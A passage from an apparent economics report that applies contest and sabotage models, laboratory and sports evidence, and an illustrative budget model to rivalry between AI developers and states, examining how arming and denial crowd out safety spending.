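A more serious objection for AI is that the model assumes a better producer is no better at making arms, but a system that writes good code for customers can also find weaknesses in a rival's software. If the fourfold advantage applied to arms as well as output, it would be like having four times the resources, 480 against 120. The more productive side would then win 55% of the time instead of 33%. So a general lead in AI capability probably doesn't make a state weaker. The penalty is more plausible for a country whose advantage is in something like consumer software.

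### When defence is strong

In the basic model, the same arms are used for attack and defence. Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares?*, separate offensive weapons from fortifications and find that there can be an equilibrium in which nobody builds offensive weapons and property is fully secure.

Peace in their model depends on the owner fortifying first and the potential attacker then deciding whether to attack. If the fortifications are strong enough, even the first weapon would take more resources to make than it could be expected to win. If the two chose at the same time, peace would break down, because an owner who expected no attack would not fortify, and an attacker who expected no fortifications would attack. This is a reason to secure a valuable AI model before anyone has organised an attempt to steal it, and to let rivals see that it is secure.

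Strong defence reduces the resources people put into conflict even when it doesn't eliminate attacks. In *The use of coercion in society*, Gonzalez builds on Grossman and Kim with a model in which everyone divides their time between producing, protecting their own output and preying on other people's. The table gives his solution for m = 1.

| Effectiveness of protection relative to predation | Share of output its owner keeps | Time spent on protection and predation together | Time spent producing |
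|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 29% | 71% |
| 9 | 90% | 17% | 83% |

When protection works better, predators earn less and spend less time on predation, so owners need to spend less time on protection. In this model, the time spent on predation always equals the time spent on protection.

Defence can be worth paying for even when it is less effective than attack. Grossman (2004), in *Peace and War in Territorial Disputes*, considers two states that could either fight over a territory or divide it and fortify the border. If the territory is worth 100, a war costs each state 25. When fear of a counterattack would not keep the peace, fortifications can do so for less than the cost of war if a dollar spent on them is more than about 34% as effective as a dollar spent on attack. At 50%, each state spends 17 on fortifications. The calculation assumes that fortifications never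 wear out or become obsolete. A data centre's security needs constant renewal as attackers find new methods, so the threshold for defending one would be higher than 34%.

Often only one side has anything worth taking. A laboratory with the best model has little reason to steal from a follower. Chowdhury and Topolyan (2025), in *The attack-and-defense conflict with the gun-and-butter dilemma*, study this case, in which the attacker can take the defender's output but can't lose its own. Suppose the defender has 100, arms cost both sides the same, and m = 1. Solving their model then shows that the defender spends about 28 and the attacker about 17, and that the defender keeps its output 62% of the time.

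The defender puts more output into arms because it gives up less by doing so. If it loses, that output would have gone to the attacker anyway, whereas the attacker loses all the output it puts into arms whether it wins or not. The conflict is also very wasteful, leaving the defender 55 worse off than in peace and the attacker only about 11 better off.

Gonzalez finds that when output grows over time, a moderate improvement in security can leave everyone worse off if conflict is decisive and people care a lot about the future. People who expect to keep more of what they produce invest more, and the growing stock of wealth then attracts more predation and needs more protection. Perfect security would still be best. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* finds a similar pattern for two states that choose their arms and then decide whether to attack. The states do best when defence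 has a large advantage, because a small amount of arms is enough to deter an attack. As the advantage moves towards attack, their welfare falls and later rises again.

### Insecurity and innovation

If a rival can take part of what a country invents, the country has less reason to invent. Gonzalez (2005), in *Insecure Property and Technological Backwardness*, argues that this risk may even lead people to turn down better technology that is free.

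In his model, two investors each choose a technology before deciding how much to produce, protect and seize. If one chooses a better technology, production becomes relatively more profitable for that investor. The other then has the advantage in fighting, for the reason given above, and takes a larger share of the joint output. So each tries to avoid being the more productive one. When the conflict is decisive enough, for example at m = 1, both choose the worst technology available.

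With smaller values of m, the two sides spend less on fighting but can still choose poor technology. In the extreme case, there is almost no fighting, but the loss remains. Gonzalez concludes that the amount of visible conflict is a misleading measure of the harm a conflict does. For AI, a count of thefts and cyber-attacks would miss any research that a laboratory never started because it expected someone to steal the results.

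The prediction that rivals will reject free technology is sensitive to the model's assumptions. In the one-period example above, when one side's productivity rises from one to four, its own expected payoff rises from 60 to 100, while its rival's rises from 60 to 200. A side would accept this improvement unless it cared mostly about its relative position. Gonzalez's model adds an earlier period in which each investor decides how much of its wealth to consume safely and how much to invest where the other can try to take it. The more productive investor then consumes less than the other in both periods.

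AI developers don't appear to be choosing worse models to avoid becoming targets, which is unsurprising if better AI also improves their ability to attack and defend. Insecurity is more likely to change what they invest in. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe work by Lee and Skaperdas on how the choice between productive capital and capital for fighting can hold back an economy for a long time. They note that for much of history castles and siege machines were far more advanced than anything made for civilian use.

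The most productive activities may also be the least secure. In another of Gonzalez's models, people choose which of two sectors to work in and whether to produce or to prey on others there. Predators are drawn to the more productive sector because it has more to take. That sector becomes less secure until it is no more rewarding than the less productive one, which attracts relatively more producers. The leading AI laboratories are obvious targets for the same reason, although they can also afford better security.

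*Predation and Accumulation* (Grossman and Kim, 1995) models two families over several generations, one of which can prey on the other. While the predators are poor, tolerating them costs the other family less than deterring them. The predators grow richer relative to their victims, whose property becomes less secure. Eventually a generation of victims builds enough defences to stop the predation, but the expense makes it accumulate productive capital more slowly than the previous generation did. A leading AI laboratory might similarly ignore copying by a weak competitor, then have to divert a lot of money from research to security once the competitor has almost caught up.

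### States and companies

The guns-and-butter model fits states better than companies, mainly because property rights are harder to enforce between states. If one American company stole another's AI model, the victim could sue and the thief's employees could go to prison. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model from a government's laboratory, no court could make the other state give it back.

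Law doesn't eliminate conflict between companies, but it changes how they pursue it. Garfinkel and Skaperdas write that in a modern state, parties to a dispute threaten to go to court, to the legislature or to the voters rather than to use force. Companies can still use the law to take what others have made. Gonzalez cites a study by Jaffe and Lerner of American patent law after 1982, which found that changes meant to make valid patents easier to enforce also encouraged people to file frivolous ones and to sue competitors who would rather pay than go to trial.

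Most spending by AI companies benefits outsiders such as customers, so it is not pure conflict. An example of pure conflict would be a lawsuit meant only to delay a competitor's release.

Even for states, the assumption that rivals can seize everything produced is far too strong. The model is easy to adjust so that they can seize only part of each other's output. With equal sides and m = 1, each side then puts into arms a share of its resources equal to half the share of output that can be seized. If each side could take a fifth of the other's output, each would put a tenth of its resources into arms.

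Military budgets suggest that the contested share of an economy is small. Chowdhury and Topolyan report that countries spent an average of 2.3% of GDP on defence in 2022. By this formula, less than 5% of output would have been open to seizure. This is only a rough guide, since the world doesn't consist of two equal rivals and nobody knows the right value of m.

The contested share is probably higher for AI than for the economy as a whole. A spy can copy a model's weights but not a steelworks, and competitors can learn from a model by using it. But the data centres, the electricity supply and most of the researchers' skill stay with the owner, so a thief with too few chips to run the weights gains only part of what the owner has.

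Denial fits the model less well. A country that blocks chip exports reduces its rival's output without receiving any of it, so any benefit it expects must come from being further ahead. Garfinkel and Skaperdas do allow open conflict to destroy part of the output, but the winner still receives whatever survives. They find that the prospect of destruction doesn't reduce arming when both sides expect to fight, because it lowers the value of winning and the value of the output given up for arms in the same proportion. If fighting destroyed a fifth of the output, two sides with 100 each would still each spend 50 on arms at m = 1, and each could expect 40 instead of 50.

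### Copied models and seized goods

The guns-and-butter model describes goods that their owner loses when someone else takes them. The owner of a copied AI model keeps the original, so applying the guns-and-butter model to copying can overstate both the owner's loss and how much the owner will spend on defence.

Suppose a model is worth 100 to a company if no other company has it, and 70 to each of two companies if both have it. Seizure would move 100 from the owner to the thief. With copying, the owner loses 30 and the copier gains 70, which raises their combined value to 140. The owner would therefore pay at most 30 to prevent copying, while the copier would pay up to 70 to do it. This could reverse the result in Chowdhury and Topolyan, where the defender spends more than the attacker.

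Commercial copying can therefore increase the useful capability in the world, at least in the short run. It still weakens the incentive to build the next model, because the developer pays the full cost of research and loses part of the income. That loss is smaller than in Gonzalez's models, where the producer always loses what a rival gains.

A military advantage, by contrast, may be worth very little once both sides have it. If a model is worth 100 to one state alone but 10 to each of two states, the owner loses 90 when the other state copies it, and the two together have 20. The owner would defend such a model almost as hard as if the thief could take it away. The copier may also gain more than 10, since it no longer faces a stronger rival. Copying a model is therefore most like seizing goods for states that mainly want to be ahead, and least like it for companies whose customers will pay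 for a good model even if others sell something similar.

### The budget that arming leaves

The guns-and-butter model does not include safety investment. If the two sides did invest in safety, they would have to fund both safety and production from what they had left after arming. Suppose each side has 100 and spends a fifth of the remainder on safety. Its safety spending would be 20 with no arming, about 13 at m = 0.5, 10 at m = 1 and about 7 at m = 2.

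If a catastrophe would destroy the joint output, neither side in this model has a reason to put less than a fifth into safety. A unit spent on safety reduces the joint output but also protects it, and each side expects to bear the same fraction of the loss as it receives of the benefit. A developer racing to build first does have a reason to spend less on safety, because it alone falls behind when it stops to run more tests. In a conflict over output, safety spending falls mainly because arms have used up the resources.

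A greater danger also does not lead the two sides to disarm. A 30% chance of catastrophe reduces by 30% the expected value of both what a side can win with its arms and the output it gives up to buy them, so the best amount of arms for a given joint output stays the same.

This argument depends on arms and AI being separate. If a state's most capable AI systems are also its weapons, a month of safety testing delays its arms as well as its products, so the state again has a reason to cut corners. More arming may then also make a catastrophe more likely, which gives each side some reason to hold back. But each side would still ignore the harm its weapons could do to everyone outside the conflict.

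## Sabotage inside contests

The guns-and-butter model fits denial poorly because nobody receives the output that denial destroys. Denial fits better in models of sabotage, where each contestant can build, damage its rivals' work, or do both.

Amegashie's 2013 survey describes a simple contest between two equal rivals, won by the one with the higher output. A contestant's output is what it builds, minus the damage its rival does, plus or minus some luck. An hour of sabotage takes as much effort as an hour of building and improves the odds of winning by the same amount, because only the gap between the two outputs matters. The chance to sabotage therefore doesn't change how many hours a contestant works in total, but each hour of sabotage replaces an hour of building.

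Suppose each rival puts in 30 hours. Without sabotage, each produces 30 units. If each spends 10 of those hours on sabotage, each builds 20 units and loses 10 of them, which leaves each with 10 units and the same even odds of winning.

The contestants in this case don't care how they divide their hours between building and sabotage, so the model can't predict how much sabotage there will be. Models that do predict it assume that sabotage takes a different amount of effort from building, or that a contestant can choose which of several rivals to damage.

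### The size of the prize

*Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (Lazear 1989) models workers who compete for rewards that depend on how they compare with their colleagues. A wider spread between prizes gives each worker more reason to win, so each works harder and also does more to hold the others back. Narrowing the spread reduces both effort and sabotage, and Lazear concludes that some narrowing is efficient.

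A wider prize spread can raise or lower output, depending on how much sabotage costs the workers. In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009) model three workers, where each act of sabotage hits both colleagues. With a prize spread of Δ, each worker builds 7Δ/24 units and destroys Δ/12 units of each colleague's output. At a spread of 96, each worker builds 28 units and loses 16, 8 to each colleague, which leaves 12. A wider spread raises output in this case. But if sabotage cost half as much, each worker would do twice as much of it and lose 32 units, more than the 28 it built, so the employer would do better to pay everyone the same.

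For AI, this means a wider gap between the prizes for first and second place can reduce total useful capability if denial is easy enough. An employer can choose the gap, but nobody sets the prizes in a race between states. Within one country, the government has some influence over the gap, for example when it decides whether to give a large contract to one AI company or divide it among several.

*Productive versus destructive efforts in contests* (Amegashie, 2012) reaches a more worrying result with a two-stage model. First, each rival can spend money to raise the other's cost of building. Then each decides how much to build, knowing what building now costs. The contestants only build when the prize is below a certain threshold. Above that threshold, a bigger prize increases sabotage but not building.

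A numerical example shows why. Suppose that m = 1, that each unit of building costs 1 at the start, and that raising the rival's unit cost costs 25 times the increase. In the second stage, two rivals who both face a unit cost of c each build V/(4c) units, where V is the prize. In the first stage, a small increase in the rival's unit cost raises a contestant's expected profit, before the cost of sabotage, by V/(4c) times the increase. Sabotage is worthwhile only while V/(4c) is above 25, which at the starting cost of 1 requires a prize above 100. With a bigger prize, the two raise each other's costs until V/(4c) falls to 25, so each builds 25 units however much bigger the prize is.

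| Prize | Units each builds | Cost per unit | Each spends on building | Each spends on sabotage | Each one's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.5 | 1 | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 25 | 1 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 200 | 25 | 2 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 400 | 25 | 4 | 100 | 75 | 25 |

Quadrupling the prize from 100 to 400 does not increase what the rivals build or what they can expect to earn. Their spending on building rises from 25 to 100 only because each has made the other's work more expensive. Someone who saw only the research budgets would think they were still mainly racing to build. A less decisive contest has a higher threshold. With m = 0.5, it would be 200 instead of 100.

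Chip export controls fit this model fairly well because they raise a rival's cost of compute before it decides how large an AI system to train. Under this model, if two governments came to believe that AI was worth far more than they had thought, they would put their additional effort into hindering each other.

The switch may be less complete in the AI race than in the model. Contestants in the model build only to win, but AI developers also build to earn money from customers, and that income grows as AI becomes more useful. The relevant prize is the prize spread, the difference between what the winner and the loser receive, rather than the whole value of AI. The threshold therefore matters more for two states seeking a military advantage than for two companies that can both make money. The model also lets contestants keep raising each other's costs at a constant price, whereas a government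 cannot extend a ban on chip sales to its rival once it covers all of them.

Other models disagree about what happens as the prize grows. In Lazear's model, building and sabotage rise together. Chen's *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments* (2003) finds that building rises while sabotage stays the same, although this depends on a special assumption about costs. None of the three models predicts that a bigger prize would reduce sabotage.

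*Rent-seeking contest with two forms of sabotaging efforts* (Minchuk, 2020) compares raising a rival's costs with directly lowering its chance of winning, and finds that only raising costs changes how much two equal rivals build. If two AI companies each persuade the same number of customers to distrust the other, the odds remain even, and another dollar spent on building gains each company as much as before. If each doubles the other's price of compute, both build half as much. Minchuk concludes that an organiser able to monitor sabotage should watch only for the kind that raises costs.

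This conclusion holds only if both sides are equally good at sabotage. Suppose only one side can damage the other's chances, and doing so moves the odds from 50:50 to 80:20 in its favor. Under the ratio form with m = 1 and a prize of 100, each side then spends 16 on building instead of 25, because extra effort changes the odds less when the contest is lopsided.

### Two rivals or ten

Konrad (2000) showed in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests* that sabotage is mainly a problem when there are few contestants. The saboteur alone puts in the effort to harm a rival, but every other contestant except the victim also benefits.

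Suppose five developers each put in 20 units of effort, so each has a 20% chance of winning. If one of them adds 5 units of effort to building, its chance rises to about 24%. If it instead cuts one rival's effort by 5 units, its chance rises only to 21%, because the victim loses about 4 percentage points and the saboteur splits them equally with the other three developers.

With n equal rivals, under the ratio form, a small amount of building raises a contestant's chance of winning n − 1 times as much as the same amount of damage to one rival. The table shows this multiple alongside total spending in the contest to build first, again for a prize of 100 and m = 1.

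| Rivals | Total spent on building | Value of a unit of damage, compared with a unit of building |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | the same |
| 3 | 67 | one half |
| 5 | 80 | one quarter |
| 10 | 90 | one ninth |

More rivals therefore mean more racing but less sabotage. Konrad's model predicts a lot of sabotage in a race between two powers, such as the United States and China, and little in a market with many AI companies. In such a market, the greater danger is that firms sacrifice safety as they hurry, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also predict. Reducing the number of leading companies to two might slow them down but would give each a stronger reason to damage the other.

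Chowdhury and Gürtler report that simulations of Amegashie's two-stage model also show no sabotage when there are many contestants. According to Konrad, the possibility of sabotage can raise total spending on the contest when there are few contestants.

The incentive to sabotage depends on how many contestants have a real chance of winning. If twenty companies sell AI models but only two could plausibly build the most capable one, those two are almost in the position of two hostile states.

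Konrad's argument also fails for acts that hurt all rivals at once. A developer that buys up scarce chips, or lobbies for a licence that only it can obtain, doesn't share the benefit with its competitors. In earlier experiments by Harbring and Irlenbusch, the number of contestants had virtually no effect on sabotage. Chowdhury and Gürtler point out that each act of sabotage in those experiments lowered every opponent's output, so the result doesn't test Konrad's prediction. They found little other evidence on that prediction.

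The same reasoning applies to allies. If several countries would benefit from slowing a rival, each would prefer that another country give up chip sales to it. The allies may therefore restrict these sales less than would serve their joint interest, unless one of them gains enough to act alone.

### The ablest and the closest

With three or more contestants, a saboteur has to choose a victim. Chowdhury and Gürtler trace this problem to Martin Shubik's 1954 work on a duel between three people. The best shooter isn't necessarily the most likely to survive, because the other two may both aim at that person first.

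*Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation* (Münster 2006) models sabotage in contests for promotion. Damaging a colleague who would have lost anyway gains the saboteur nothing, so the most dangerous rival suffers most. When damage simply adds up and every contestant sabotages every other, all of them have the same chance of winning. If one rival were more likely to win than another, a saboteur could improve their own chances without extra effort by shifting some sabotage from the weaker rival to the stronger one.

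Ability can then make little difference. In one of Münster's examples, three contestants each win a third of the time even though one has costs up to 2.5 times as high as the other two. If one contestant is far enough ahead, the others attack only that contestant, but it keeps some of its advantage. In Chen's model, by contrast, the most able contestant may not have the best chance of winning.

Münster finds that the most able contestants may prefer to stay out of a contest that allows sabotage. A leading AI company is unlikely to leave the industry for this reason, but it could try to look less threatening to its rivals. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a model in which contestants hold back in the early rounds to avoid becoming targets later. An AI company might similarly keep its best system secret, which would also make it harder for outsiders to judge what that system could do.

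*Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage* finds that when there are several winners, contestants direct their sabotage at weaker opponents. If there is room for only four profitable AI companies among five contenders, each mainly needs to avoid coming last, so the weakest company is at greater risk of sabotage than the leader.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Contests with multiplicative sabotage effect*, find that when there are only two rivals, the more productive one doesn't necessarily suffer more attacks, and that sabotage can be heavier when the two are close in productivity.

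The ratio form suggests that closeness matters because sabotage helps most when either side could win. At m = 1, cutting a rival's effective effort by 1% raises a contestant's chance of winning by about 0.25 percentage points if the odds are even, but by only 0.09 points if they are 90:10. A state that is just losing its lead in AI therefore has more reason to deny its rival chips than one that is far ahead. In *Racing to the Precipice*, well-matched teams also cut safety the most, so a close race may be dangerous because of both sabotage and neglected safety.

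### Experiments with students and workers

Saboteurs usually hide what they do, so most of the evidence comes from laboratories and sport, where researchers can observe sabotage. The stakes there are small, and the rules are clear and enforced. Researchers can use this evidence to test whether sabotage rises or falls when the prize or the penalty changes, but not to estimate how much sabotage two states would commit if the prize were military superiority and the penalty might be war.

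Harbring and Irlenbusch tested the three-worker model above with 336 students in Germany. Each group of four had one employer and three workers and played 30 rounds. In each round, the employer chose the total pay and a prize spread between 0 and 192, and the workers then chose how much to build and how much to sabotage. A random number represented luck. The students earned about €19 on average.

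| Effect of one more unit of prize spread | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Building by each worker | +0.292 | +0.110 |
| Sabotage by each worker | +0.083 | +0.041 |
| Output of each worker | +0.125 | +0.030 |

Lazear correctly predicted the direction of both effects, but the students reacted much less than the model's perfectly calculating workers would. Because each act of sabotage hit two colleagues, the sabotage destroyed about three quarters of the extra building. The students also committed some sabotage when everyone earned the same, so the prize wasn't their only motive.

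The employers seem to have understood the problem. They chose a contest in 59% of cases when sabotage was possible and in about 85% when it wasn't.

Sabotage was lower in two other versions of the experiment. When the instructions called the destructive activity "sabotage" instead of giving it a neutral label, its average level fell from 9.5 to 7.1. When all four members of a group could message one another, it fell to 4.4 and average output more than doubled, from 15.4 to 34.7. Many of these groups settled on high equal pay in return for hard work. The benefits of communication disappeared in the last round, when no future cooperation was left to protect. These results offer some encouragement for talks between AI rivals, as long as both sides expect to keep dealing with each other. However, two states have no equivalent of the experiment's employer, who could remove the prize spread at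 will.

Merely expecting sabotage can discourage effort and investment. Amegashie's survey describes an experiment by Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2010) in which people did a clerical task and then judged the quantity and quality of one another's work. They could understate a competitor's performance at no cost, and they did. Because people anticipated this, they made less effort on the task. An AI laboratory might likewise invest less in a new data centre if it expected a rival to disable the facility. But a laboratory could also spend more on protection, which the participants in the experiment could not do.

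Chowdhury and Gürtler also report experiments on contests with three people and more than one round. Contestants who were ahead at the start of the final round suffered more sabotage, so people worked less in the early rounds. Hiding the early results restored some of that effort. For AI, this adds to the case against publishing how close rivals are, although secrecy would also hide information that regulators need.

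In laboratory experiments, people sabotage less when the victim can find out who did it and retaliate. But in an experiment by Bolle, Tan and Zizzo (2014), where victims' revenge could provoke further revenge, destruction sometimes escalated to the worst possible outcome. Rival states are closer to the second case, since neither can stop the other from retaliating again.

Evidence from real offices is thinner. A survey of Australian employees by Drago and Garvey found that people helped their colleagues less when promotion brought larger gains. Chowdhury and Gürtler count this as indirect evidence of sabotage, because refusing help also lowers a colleague's performance. They also cite Microsoft under Steve Ballmer, where managers ranked employees against one another. One engineer said that people sabotaged colleagues' work openly, and also subtly by withholding information. The closest equivalent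 in AI may be a laboratory that keeps a useful safety finding to itself because publishing it would help a competitor.

### Judo, horse racing and football

Judo fighters receive a penalty for illegally blocking an attack or avoiding combat. Until 2009, the first penalty gave the opponent a small score. A rule change then reduced it to a warning that didn't affect the score, but left later penalties unchanged. In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter (2012) treated these offences as sabotage and compared the fights at the 2007 and 2009 world championships, 1,422 in all.

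| | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters with no penalty | 66.3% | 42.3% |
| Fighters with two or more penalties | 10.0% | 30.3% |
| Average penalties per fighter | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| Average time to the first penalty | 139 seconds | 107 seconds |
| Fights decided by penalties | 10.6% | 17.3% |

Second and later penalties increased even though the punishment for them had not become lighter. Balafoutas and colleagues suggest that fighters used the unpunished first offence as soon as they were in difficulty, then continued when the fight seemed to require it. A rule that tolerates small acts of sabotage may therefore also lead to larger ones. Penalties had been falling before the change, so an existing upward trend doesn't explain the result. The data can't rule out that referees gave penalties more readily once the first was only a warning.

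Higher-ranked judo fighters were the victims more often, and lower-ranked fighters committed slightly more of the offences. Münster's explanation, in which several rivals all attack the leader, doesn't apply because each fight has only two people. A weaker fighter with little hope of winning by attacking may have more to gain from spoiling the other's attacks. If this is also true of AI, the state that is behind has more reason to use sabotage. But the leading state often has better ways to hold its rival back, such as control over the supply of chips, and a judo fighter has no equivalent.

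Evidence from horse racing suggests that sabotage is more likely in closer contests. In a handicap race, the better horses carry extra weight, which makes the result less certain. Brown and Chowdhury (2016), in *The Hidden Perils of Affirmative Action*, argue that handicapping can also lead jockeys to interfere with their rivals, for example by forcing another horse off its line. Amegashie's survey describes their data on 9,646 British races in 2010, which included 2,564 allegations of interference and 847 guilty verdicts. Interference was substantially more likely in handicap races. Rosenberg found the same pattern in British races in 2019.

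This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that close rivals sabotage more. But evenly matched horses also run closer together, so some of the extra collisions may be accidents. If the effect is real, a policy that helps weaker AI developers catch up, such as subsidised compute, could increase sabotage as well as building.

From the 1995–96 season, Spanish football awarded three points for a win instead of two, making a win worth more relative to a draw. Del Corral, Prieto-Rodriguez and Simmons compared that season with the one before and found that teams in the lead became more likely to have a player sent off. A larger goal difference generally made a sending-off less likely, which is further evidence that people commit more sabotage when a contest is close.

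Garicano and Palacios-Huerta studied the same change, using as a comparison another competition in which the same teams played but the rewards hadn't changed. Teams fielded more attackers and more defenders, and they committed more fouls. As in Lazear's model, a bigger prize increased both productive effort and sabotage. Fouls are better evidence of sabotage than the number of defenders, because a defender who intercepts a pass is simply playing well.

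Chen and Lu (2025), in *Competition penalty*, found that observers overestimate how much competitors sabotage each other, partly because they focus too much on what the winner gains and too little on the competitors' wish to appear competent. If officials make the same mistake about a rival state's AI programme, they may spend too much on defence or retaliate for an accident.

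## How a budget divides between capability, denial and safety

Models of the race to build first include safety but leave out denial, while models of sabotage cover denial without safety. A small model that includes capability, denial and safety can show how much of a budget each kind of rivalry leaves for safety. The model below is an illustration made for this report from published parts. It is not itself a published result, and its percentages are not forecasts.

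Two equal rivals each have a fixed budget, which they divide among capability (x), denial (g) and safety (s), so that x + g + s = 1. They have no other use for the money. Each rival's strength is

z = xᵐgᵈ

and the first wins with probability z₁ / (z₁ + z₂), which is the ratio form again. The exponent m is the decisiveness of capability, as before, and d is the decisiveness of denial. If one rival spends twice as much as the other on denial and the same on capability, its odds are 2 to 1 at d = 1 and 16 to 1 at d = 4.

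*Multi-activity contests* (Arbatskaya and Mialon, 2010) derives the product form from a few general rules, including that the odds stay the same if both players double their effort in an activity. In the paper's examples, each activity improves a player's own performance, as when a firm becomes more efficient and also lobbies the government. The formula also works for denial because the odds depend only on the ratio of z₁ to z₂, so it makes no difference whether the first rival's denial multiplies its own strength or divides the other's.

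The winner receives a prize worth xᵇ, since a more capable system is worth more. The prize survives, meaning that no catastrophe destroys it, with a probability proportional to sᵏ. The winner's own spending determines both. The exponents b and k measure how much capability adds to the prize and how much safety adds to the chance of survival. (This k is unrelated to the k in the difference form.)

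*Racing to the Precipice* makes the same assumption about safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a paper on firms promising in advance to share extreme profits, restates that model and notes that a disaster reduces every firm's payoff to zero. The same is true here, and for now the loser gets nothing even without a disaster.

### Deriving the split

A rival's expected payoff is its chance of winning, times the value of the prize, times the chance that the prize survives:

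U₁ = p₁ × x₁ᵇ × s₁ᵏ

where p₁ = z₁ / (z₁ + z₂). The split that maximises U₁ also maximises its logarithm, which is easier to work with because it turns the product into a sum:

ln U₁ = ln p₁ + b ln x₁ + k ln s₁

One more unit of safety spending adds k/s, the derivative of k ln s, to this sum. One more unit of capability spending adds b/x by making the prize more valuable and m(1 − p)/x by improving the chance of winning. Equal rivals each win half the time, so p = 1/2 and the second term becomes m/(2x). Denial only affects the chance of winning, so one more unit of it adds d/(2g).

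The halves appear because a rival's chance of winning rises proportionally less than its strength. If one of two equal rivals becomes 1% stronger, its chance rises from 50% to about 50.25%, a relative increase of half a percent. A 1% increase in the value of the prize raises the expected payoff by 1%.

| One more unit spent on | Adds to the logarithm of the payoff |
|---|---|
| Capability | (m/2 + b) / x |
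| Denial | (d/2) / g |
| Safety | k / s |

At the best split these three amounts are equal. If a unit of safety added more than a unit of denial, for instance, the rival could do better by moving money from denial to safety. Spending on each use must therefore be proportional to the top of its fraction. Doubling all three to remove the halves gives

x : g : s = (m + 2b) : d : 2k

If the two rivals cooperated, they would spend nothing on denial, because one of them wins however they divide their budgets. They would instead maximise xᵇsᵏ, which gives x : s = b : k.

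### Safety's share in four cases

The table uses m = 1, b = 1/2 and k = 1/4, mainly to keep the arithmetic easy. These values give a ratio of 2 : d : 1/2. The last two columns follow from the same formulas, with the chance of catastrophe under cooperation set at 10%.

| | Capability | Denial | Safety | Chance of catastrophe | Each rival's expected payoff (cooperation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
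| Cooperation | 67% | 0% | 33% | 10% | 100 |
| Race without denial (d = 0) | 80% | 0% | 20% | 21% | 96 |
| Race with denial, d = 1 | 57% | 29% | 14% | 27% | 75 |
| Race with denial, d = 4 | 31% | 62% | 8% | 38% | 47 |

Racing and denial reduce safety in different ways. Cooperating rivals spend twice as much on capability as on safety. When they race, they spend four times as much, because capability also helps them win. Spending on denial draws from capability and safety in equal proportion, much as arming does in the guns-and-butter model, so the ratio stays at four to one.

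Safety's share is 2k / (m + 2b + d + 2k), so a rise in m cuts it by as much as an equal rise in d. A race with m = 2 and d = 0 leaves 14% for safety, the same as a race with m = 1 and d = 1. Someone who saw only the safety budget could not tell which kind of rivalry had reduced it, but they could tell from the capability budget, which is 86% in the first case and 57% in the second.

The payoffs suggest that rivals would gain much more from giving up denial than from giving up the race. At d = 1, an agreement to stop all denial would raise each rival's expected payoff from 75 to 96. A further agreement to stop racing would add only 4, because the more capable system that racing produces makes up for most of the extra danger. The second agreement would also cut the chance of catastrophe from 21% to 10%, but those 4 points are a poor guide to what the rest of the world would gain, because they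 include only the rivals' own losses from a catastrophe.

An agreement to stop denial might not last, though. Arbatskaya and Mialon find that two sufficiently similar players are both better off if both are barred from one of the activities, but that each will break the agreement if the activity costs it little enough. The product form makes the temptation extreme because, as in the ratio form, a player who spends even a cent on denial beats one who spends nothing on it.

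If a model multiplies capability by denial, a company that spends nothing on denial gets nothing from its capability. That is hard to believe of AI, where a company can beat its competitors without ever harming them. If the model adds the two, rivals can spend nothing on denial until it becomes effective enough. The multiplying model is therefore better suited to studying rivals who already practise denial than to predicting whether they will start.

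The percentages also depend heavily on k, which has no direct estimate but can be roughly inferred from Gan's calculations. When every racing laboratory raises its safety share from 5% to 10% of compute, the chance of surviving the takeoff period rises from 25% to 32.5%. That rise corresponds to a k of about 0.38, although the laboratories also speed up their research at the same time. Under the common rule, where catastrophe is already unlikely, the same change raises survival only from 94.2% to 95%, which corresponds to a k of about 0.01.

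With k = 0.38, safety gets 43% of the budget under cooperation, 28% in a race, 20% at d = 1 and 11% at d = 4. With k = 0.01, it gets 2% under cooperation and 1% in a race. Because the shares depend so heavily on k, the model can't show how much AI developers ought to spend on safety, but the order of the four cases is the same for every positive value of the exponents.

### If the loser's system can also do harm

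Survival may also depend on what the loser spends on safety. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* describes several ways a system's reliability can depend on many people's efforts, including the *total effort* case, where it depends on the sum of their efforts, and the *weakest link* case, where it depends on whoever does least.

Suppose survival depends on the two rivals' combined safety, (s₁ + s₂)ᵏ. One more unit of safety from either of them then adds k/(s₁ + s₂), which is half of k/s when both spend the same. The ratio becomes

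x : g : s = (m + 2b) : d : k

Safety's share of the budget falls from 20% to 11% in a race without denial, from 14% to 8% at d = 1, and from 8% to 4% at d = 4. Cooperating rivals would still spend 33% on safety. The share falls because each rival *free rides* on the other's safety work, as in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model when the loser's safety counts as much as the winner's.

In the weakest-link case, neither rival gains by being safer than the other. If both spend the same share of their budgets on safety, and that share is no more than 20%, neither gains by spending less, because that would increase the danger by more than it improved the odds of winning. Two rivals racing without denial could therefore settle at any common share up to 20%. An unenforced promise could keep them at 20%, provided each expected the other to honor it, but not at the 33% they would choose if they cooperated.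 With denial at d = 1, the highest share they could sustain is 14%.

The two systems might also be separate dangers, so that the world survives only if neither causes a catastrophe. Survival is then proportional to s₁ᵏ × s₂ᵏ. A racing rival still puts 20% of its budget into safety, since its own system is as dangerous to it as before. Cooperating rivals would now spend 50%, because each unit of safety protects them both. Racing reduces safety spending the most in this case, relative to cooperation, even though racing rivals spend a larger share on safety than in the total-effort case.

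*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes a more hopeful argument about the same danger. If a loser's badly aligned AI could also cause a catastrophe, each side may do best to pause regardless of what the other does, so both would pause. Rivals in the budget model can choose how to spend their money but cannot pause, so the model may be too pessimistic about rivals who believe the danger is very high.

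### If the loser keeps something

So far the loser has received nothing, an assumption that is too harsh for most companies and perhaps for most states. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two rivals who can race or adopt a moratorium. A player receives 1 for winning safely and 1 − W for losing safely, where W is the size of the winner's advantage, between 0 and 1. W has nearly the same role as enmity in *Racing to the Precipice*.

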